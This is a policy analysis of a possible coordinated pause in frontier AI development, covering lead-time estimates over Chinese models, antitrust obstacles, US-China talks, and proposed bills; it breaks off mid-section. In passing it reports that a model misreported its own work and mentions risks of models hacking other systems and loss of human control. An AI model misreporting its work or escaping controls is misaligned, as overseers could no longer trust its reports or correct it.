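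The two companies also have reasons to exaggerate. A long pause makes a developer look responsible, and a large setback supports its argument that governments should make everyone slow down together. They might instead play down the setback to reassure investors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing. To measure the setback, outsiders would also need each company's training schedule from before a pause and its sales and technical progress afterwards.

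## How long a pause could last before outsiders catch up

If every leading American developer stopped training, Chinese companies and anyone building on downloadable models would continue, and the American lead would last only until they caught up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. "Rarely more than" makes his figure closer to a maximum than an average, and most independent estimates fall between four and eight months.

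### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. More recently, it compared open-weight models from any country with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

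Government testers have looked at individual Chinese models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, with those of older closed models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

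| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Abilities covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and US models | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | Cyber, software, mathematics, science, abstract reasoning | About 8 months |
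| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Chinese and US models | Not specified | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The choice of method alone can change the estimated lag between open and closed models from four months to about seven. In its newer comparison, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once an older closed model is no longer significantly better, which gives a lag of four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. A third method converts the average difference in scores, which was 8 points, into time. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress.

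Estimates of the gap also depend on the tests used. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were one to three months old. In its private tests, CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, though CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

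Two measures of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), reflected a common reaction. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 recent software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

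K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. An outsider would therefore already have passed the threshold if developers had agreed to pause before any model could do this at all. K3 would have been well short of a threshold that required success in half of all attempts.

These estimates also cover only models that testers can access. Anthropic has used finished models internally without releasing them, so American companies' real lead may be longer than the gap between releases, though Chinese companies may be holding back models too. All the independent estimates were made before GPT-6 Astra and the other American releases of the autumn.

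Smaller and new firms can download an open model and train it further, which puts them only slightly behind whoever released it. Running it is also cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at the same simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A law could stop such firms only in countries that joined a pause.

### What a pause costs in lead time

If outsiders keep their usual pace and the leaders stop completely, every week of pause uses up a week of lead. A six-week pause would use up about 12% of a 12-month lead, 23% of a six-month lead and 35% of a four-month lead.

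Outsiders may speed up or slow down, however, and leaders may not stop completely. Let L be the lead in months, f the outsiders' pace during the pause as a share of their usual pace, and g the same share for the leaders. After a pause of D months, the remaining lead is

L − (f − g)D.

The outsiders catch up after L/(f − g) months if f is greater than g. The values of f and g in the next table are illustrative.

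| Assumption | f | g | Time to use up a 6-month lead | Time to use up a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop; outsiders keep their pace | 1 | 0 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Leaders stop; outsiders fall to half pace | 0.5 | 0 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Leaders' research keeps a quarter of their pace | 1 | 0.25 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Outsiders at half pace; leaders at a quarter | 0.5 | 0.25 | 24 months | 48 months |
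| Leaders stop; outsiders speed up by half | 1.5 | 0 | 4 months | 8 months |

Outsiders would slow down if they depend on copying. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, which would leave an imitator with fewer answers to learn from. A pause would cut off new material only if it covered releases as well as pretraining. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

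Outsiders would also find it easier to match the paused companies' models than to surpass them. They know that the leaders' results are possible and can often see how they were achieved, but to go further they would have to work out the next advances themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is measured by whether China would push the frontier far forward by itself.

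A leading company that continues safety research or small experiments during a pause keeps more of its lead, but it also gets closer to the model it meant to delay. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimates that, because research continues, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is less than 2% of a six-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic has lost very little ground to its rivals, and the world has gained little beyond whatever work Anthropic's staff do in those six weeks.

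A legal waiting period would use up much more of the lead. Lifland projects that Amodei's 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would add 3.5 to 5 months to the time needed to reach AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If outsiders were exempt and kept their pace, the delay would use up 58% to 83% of a six-month lead, or 29% to 42% of a 12-month one. Lifland stresses that the projection is very uncertain.

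Outsiders could erase the lead immediately by stealing the weights of the leaders' best model, though the theft would not give them the staff, chips or methods to build a better one. When developers are racing, the victim soon has a newer model and regains some of its lead. During a pause it does not, so the stolen model remains as good as the leaders' best until training resumes, which makes security more valuable to a company that pauses.

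Limited access to chips also slows outsiders. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power because of their own innovation and American export controls. If a chip shortage held Chinese developers to half their usual pace, a six-month lead would last a year. But the lags in the first table arose while controls were already in force, so assuming that the same controls will halve the pace would count their effect twice. Only tighter controls or a growing need for chips would slow outsiders further.

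### Whether export controls make a pause easier

Amodei wants to create a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined the United States two years ahead of China, with six months of that lead available for making models safe. He called this his best guess and said it might be futile. Six months would use up half or all of the lead he describes now.

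In September he therefore called for talks with China alongside restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. By November he was asking Congress for three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

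Export controls may also make China less willing to join a pause. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended a 2024 meeting between officials from both countries in Switzerland. They said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

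This suspicion is reasonable from Beijing's position. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing the American lead, so a joint pause would keep China in second place. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

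The controls have also had a side effect. DW reports that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have concentrated on open models that are good enough for most purposes. Those models would be the hardest to include in any pause.

Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research first. This would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

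Both plans depend on a guess about whether the Chinese government would ever accept limits. If it wouldn't, controls are the only way to lengthen a pause. If it might, a negotiator could use the threat of tighter controls or an offer to relax them, but controls that the US refuses to discuss give China no reason to agree. The 2024 talks support the worry about distrust, but they are weaker evidence that relaxing controls would have led to an agreement, because the Chinese side also doubted that runaway AI was a real danger.

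### Talks between the United States and China

After the failure in Switzerland, the two governments reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

Formal talks resumed in September. China's Commerce Ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Discussing AI in trade talks makes it easier for China to raise chip restrictions again. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

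The US and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it AI and said the next exchange would be "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, also gives November.

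The incident channel would need rules that neither announcement included. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

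By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026).

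The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and then a full pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each country keep its deterrent. The September agreement does less than the easiest of these, because it bans nothing. If the exchange on testing takes place, it could make it easier to agree on common tests, which a joint pause would need.

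Chinese officials have publicly supported dialogue and cooperation in general terms, but none of the Chinese statements about the September agreement includes an offer to limit training or admit inspectors. Chinese academics are also wary of the American companies. Experts at Fudan University in Shanghai examined the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's policy proposals and described a gap between technology companies' safety claims and "their concrete interests".

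Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. The United States is ahead, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A longer American lead would allow a longer pause, and by his reasoning it could also make China more willing to talk, because China would have less hope of winning. Beijing's objections suggest that a longer lead would make China less willing to talk, at least when the lead comes from export controls.

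## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree to pause

American companies would have to agree among themselves to pause before they could offer China a joint pause, and US competition law may forbid such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

Courts apply this rule in two ways. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output, as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", where the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by producing a better product, but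 the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Suppose three leading companies agree not to release a new frontier model for six months. Their customers keep paying $20 a month for older models, and no company has to cut its price or improve its service to match a rival's new release. This looks like an agreement to restrict output, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might hold it illegal per se.

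A court might decline to condemn a pause automatically and instead judge it under the rule of reason, which requires a closer look. The Supreme Court did this in 1984 with limits on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a competition at all unless they agree on some rules. AI companies could not easily make the same argument, since they already sell models without any such agreement. They would have to argue that a pause is too unfamiliar for courts to condemn without a closer look. Even if a court accepted that argument, it could still find the pause illegal under the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court did with the football limits.

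Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a pause cost 20 million subscribers $6 each, their losses would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount. A company worth more than $1 trillion could afford this. It might worry more about years of litigation, a court order ending the pause, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

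### Four ways to pause

The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. The ratings in the table broadly follow Felstead's analyses, and the other columns list facts that would probably matter to a court.

| Design | Legal risk | Facts that raise it | Facts that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions made in public | Low | Private talks beforehand; a promise to stop if rivals do | Each company has its own reasons and recorded them at the time |
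| Shared safety tests | Fairly low | Companies exchange release dates or prices; they must act on the results | Each company decides how to respond |
| Common auditor whose finding stops everyone | Uncertain | Companies set the thresholds or can dismiss the auditor | Objective tests; the auditor reports only a pass or a fail |
| Direct agreement to halt | High | No end date; the halt covers models nobody has found dangerous | A specific danger triggers a short halt, which outsiders can review |

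Section 1 does not apply to a company that pauses by itself, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Courts also do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. The halts that OpenAI and Anthropic each made in August were therefore probably lawful, even though they seem to have overlapped. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals did is legally riskier. If every rival accepted it publicly, a court could find an agreement without any signed document.

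Shared tests have a precedent in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, Felstead notes. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix problems before release. It would also be legally riskier, because a company might learn what its rival was about to sell.

With a common auditor, the companies don't deal with each other directly, but if one fails a test, the others still have to stop. The companies could argue that each had signed a separate contract with the auditor. A similar argument failed in 1939, when the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired by each accepting the same terms from cinema operators, knowing that the plan needed all of them. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would at least give the companies an arguable case for the rule of reason.

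The features that make a direct agreement work also make it legally dangerous. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties are evidence of an agreement and its terms. A pause also holds better when every frontier developer joins, but this adds to the legal danger because customers then have no alternative supplier. Federal guidelines in force until 2024 generally presumed joint research lawful if at least three other independent projects could substitute for it, and a pause by every frontier developer would leave no such projects.

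### Why a safety motive may not be a defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would produce badly designed and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and does not let an industry decide otherwise. In 1990 the court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington who refused to defend poor clients until the city paid more, although the lawyers said higher pay would improve their clients' defence.

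AI companies could argue that safety is part of quality, so a joint pause would give customers better products. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, and customers would presumably pay more for one that did not. But this argument covers only harm that customers care about, whereas the main reason for a pause is to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because most of the risk would fall on people who are not party to any sale. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably stops courts from weighing such benefits at all. The expert's reading fits the earlier decisions better, though none of them involved a danger on this scale.

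The law firm Holland & Knight advises companies to think about how they frame an agreement, because a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. This is sensible legal advice, but companies that each set their own timetable are not pausing together.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

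On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying users nationwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared.

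The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. In their complaint, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". According to Huamani, they say the coordination dates back to the July staff letter on pacing.

The letter seems to be weak evidence because it asked the government to act, and American law generally protects joint requests to government. The plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or antitrust exemptions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

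The public statements of 12 September are also weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Altman agreed with the general aim, but the specific promise he matched was to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, which is hard to reconcile with such an agreement. Private messages could be more damaging. Business Today cites a report that the companies were also discussing a joint standards body, and if the case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand records of those talks.

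The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to allow the separation, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision leaves open whether the companies had an illegal agreement.

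By contrast, several non-profit groups asked a Californian state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI by the same four companies and Meta, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### Existing protections

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. In a business review letter, the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A favourable letter would reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, and the department could change its mind later. The letter could also arrive too late if a dangerous model had already triggered the pause. Companies could avoid the delay by submitting the whole scheme for review before any model failed a test.

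The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead reports that by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into such collaboration, and that several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI companies. The agencies do not appear to have replaced the guidelines, and on 17 November the Chamber of Commerce's experts were still asking for guidance. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but these would not bind private plaintiffs.

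The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Jointly designing and running safety tests would probably qualify. A pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that limit members' other research, as a halt to training would. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review.

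The same Act offers similar protection to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. A standards body must also follow open procedures and balance different interests, which a group of three leading developers might not do. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety standards association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A standards body could safely publish a common test for dangerous capabilities, but its members could face antitrust liability if they also promised each other to stop when a model failed.

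A government order gives companies the best protection under competition law, because a company that pauses because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would instead have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

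Encouragement from officials does not exempt rivals from competition law. In 1940, oil companies accused of fixing prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved it, but the court held that this gave them no immunity. Companies that agreed to stop training under a voluntary arrangement like September's White House accord would face the same problem.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

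U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. They presented it mainly as a way for companies to share information about Chinese espionage, and the press release from Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), does not mention pauses. But the bill would also exempt from competition law agreements to reduce certain security risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI.

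The risks it lists include loss of human control, help with biological or cyber weapons, and AI that improves itself in ways that make such harm more likely. A pause prompted by recursive self-improvement could therefore qualify. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, so they could stop within days of a bad test result.

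The exemption offers less protection than it first appears to, because it is a defence that companies would have to prove in court and would not prevent anyone from suing. They would need to show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had any other purpose. If a pause also spared a company a large training bill or held back a rival that was ahead, plaintiffs could argue that this was part of its purpose, and internal emails welcoming either effect could defeat the defence.

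The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause by showing that it was likely to increase the security risks overall. Those risks include China developing AI that threatens American security. An administration that opposed slowing down could argue that the pause was helping China catch up, and the estimates that China is a few months behind would become evidence in court.

The bill protects competitors and customers less well than its sponsors suggest. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but in the text that prohibition limits only the exemption for sharing information. For joint delays, the public would have to rely on the purpose test and on the Justice Department, because the department must keep the notices secret and outsiders might not know that a pause existed. The bill also sets no maximum length for a pause.

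Google supports the bill, which has a companion in the House of Representatives. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*) and had received no votes by August (PolicyRisk, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an effort to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defence legislation.

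### European and British law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits, so it fits a halt to training more closely than the Sherman Act does. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

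European law also offers a clearer way to defend such an agreement. The companies must show that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission applied these conditions and let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. AI companies could cite that decision in support of a pause to prevent harm to the public. They would have more trouble showing that competition remained if every leading developer had stopped. Companies that paused would also give up one benefit the EU expects from joint research, "a quicker launch" of new products.

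The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition and exemption. Both the EU and the UK can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Whether companies need a waiver

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said officials did not need to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, later said the companies could work together on safety without one.

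Whether AI companies need new legal protection to cooperate depends on the kind of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models without a waiver, and a properly run standards body could go further. But Amodei has also suggested that companies coordinate on how much computing power they use for training and how far they let AI improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. Such an agreement would restrict what the companies make, and a waiver that covers only conversations would not apply to it. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from private lawsuits.

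Fear of the law may prevent some cooperation that is legal. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers do not think the law is clear enough for researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that the problem may be worse for start-ups. Employees of some leading developers say the same in private. Their account should be treated with some caution, because companies also find it convenient to blame the law when they don't cooperate, but the September lawsuit shows that even public statements can lead to legal costs.

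Some critics think the companies want the waiver for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would entrench the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed a special exemption, and one warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many answered, so their views can't be taken as representative of the field.

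Competition authorities have an economic reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to pause. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to win customers from the other two. If all three stop, each saves $10 billion and keeps roughly the customers it had, so they would gain from the pause even if none of them thought AI was dangerous.

However, the gain would last only until smaller developers and open models caught up, and a halt by the leaders would give them time to do so. An ordinary cartel would try to prevent that. Anthropic would be especially exposed because its revenue depends heavily on new models. A pause would be much more useful to a cartel if it came with rules that also held back smaller firms. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's legislative framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million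 or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. This partly answers the objection, but a growing company would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

Congress could make a safety exemption harder to abuse by requiring companies to publish their agreement, giving the agreement an end date and letting someone other than the companies set the threshold. Companies should also remain free to compete on price and to develop models below the threshold. The Banks-Schiff bill requires none of this for a joint delay, so critics would have good reason to ask for amendments even if they accepted that a pause might be necessary.

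## What governments have done to support or block a joint pause

A government that wanted a joint pause could protect companies from lawsuits, bring them together, set the capability threshold and test models against it. It could also order developers to stop, punish any that continued, extend the pause to companies that had refused to sign it, and compensate those that lost money by waiting. The United States has brought together its leading developers and held back some of their releases, but no government has publicly ordered a frontier developer to stop training.

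The table compares existing measures with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. "US executive action" means the Trump administration's reviews of new models and its use of export controls.

| Job | White House Accord | US executive action | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California and New York laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene companies | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, to draft a code of practice |
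| Set the threshold | No | None published | Developers, within federal minimum rules | Developers | Developers, guided by the code |
| Test models | Auditors the companies hire | Voluntary review before release | Verifiers the government licenses | No | The European Commission may test |
| Order a stop | No | Release only | Training, internal use and release | No | Release in the EU only |
| Punish defection | No | Through export controls | Up to $10 million a day; criminal charges | Fines for breaking reporting rules or the company's own policy | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
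| Bind non-signatories | No | Yes | Yes, if they do business in the US | Yes | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |
| Compensate for delay | No | No | No | No | No |

Compensation would matter most if only some developers stopped, because they would lose customers to the others. A legal halt that bound every competitor would reduce the need for it, though the companies would still have to pay for idle chips.

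### What the employees asked for

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

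This request is modest, because a government could provide every tool the signatories wanted and still have no power to stop a company that ignored the results.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signatories say the effort has to be international, but they could not explain how to persuade China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Among the signatories, his objection applies to Amodei, who runs a company, but hardly to the engineers and researchers, because they cannot halt their employers' training runs.

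The companies were also divided. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

### Trump's opposition to slowing down

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. He called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when business leaders had before called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN reports. The same day he said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

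Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AI shares fell worldwide on the day of his post, after the companies' leaders called for slower development. A long pause would therefore threaten both American competitiveness and the stock market.

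President Trump's administration has nevertheless held models back. On 2 June he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts this with President Biden's mandatory rules, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

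Officials soon went beyond voluntary review. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive technology. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Nolan writes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency.

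Treating similar models from two companies alike is a rough version of a shared threshold. But companies could not plan a joint pause around a threshold that officials had not published. Export controls are also poorly suited to halting training, since they are meant to control who gets access to a technology.

### The White House Accord

The Accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September does not call for a slowdown. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

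The White House announced no way to enforce these promises, which Trump called "morally binding". The Accord sets no capability threshold and no conditions for stopping. The companies also did not promise to build the verification tools their employees had requested in July.

At first the Accord had no deadlines either. The administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported:

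- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce technical controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for its controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

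*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies face no penalty for missing these dates. The standards are also internal to each company, so all six could meet the January deadline with different standards.

Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors, in an article whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells these assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still good, because a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

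Zuckerberg called the Accord a start, and it could become a useful one. If all the developers hired the same auditor and gave it equal access, that auditor could do much of what Alaga and Schuett wanted from a mutual auditor. Nvidia could also help by sharing its sales records, which would be valuable for a chip inventory. The published commitments don't include either step.

### How the FRONTIER Act could stop training

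Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would apply to any developer doing business in the United States that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later finetuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by shifting computation from pretraining to those stages.

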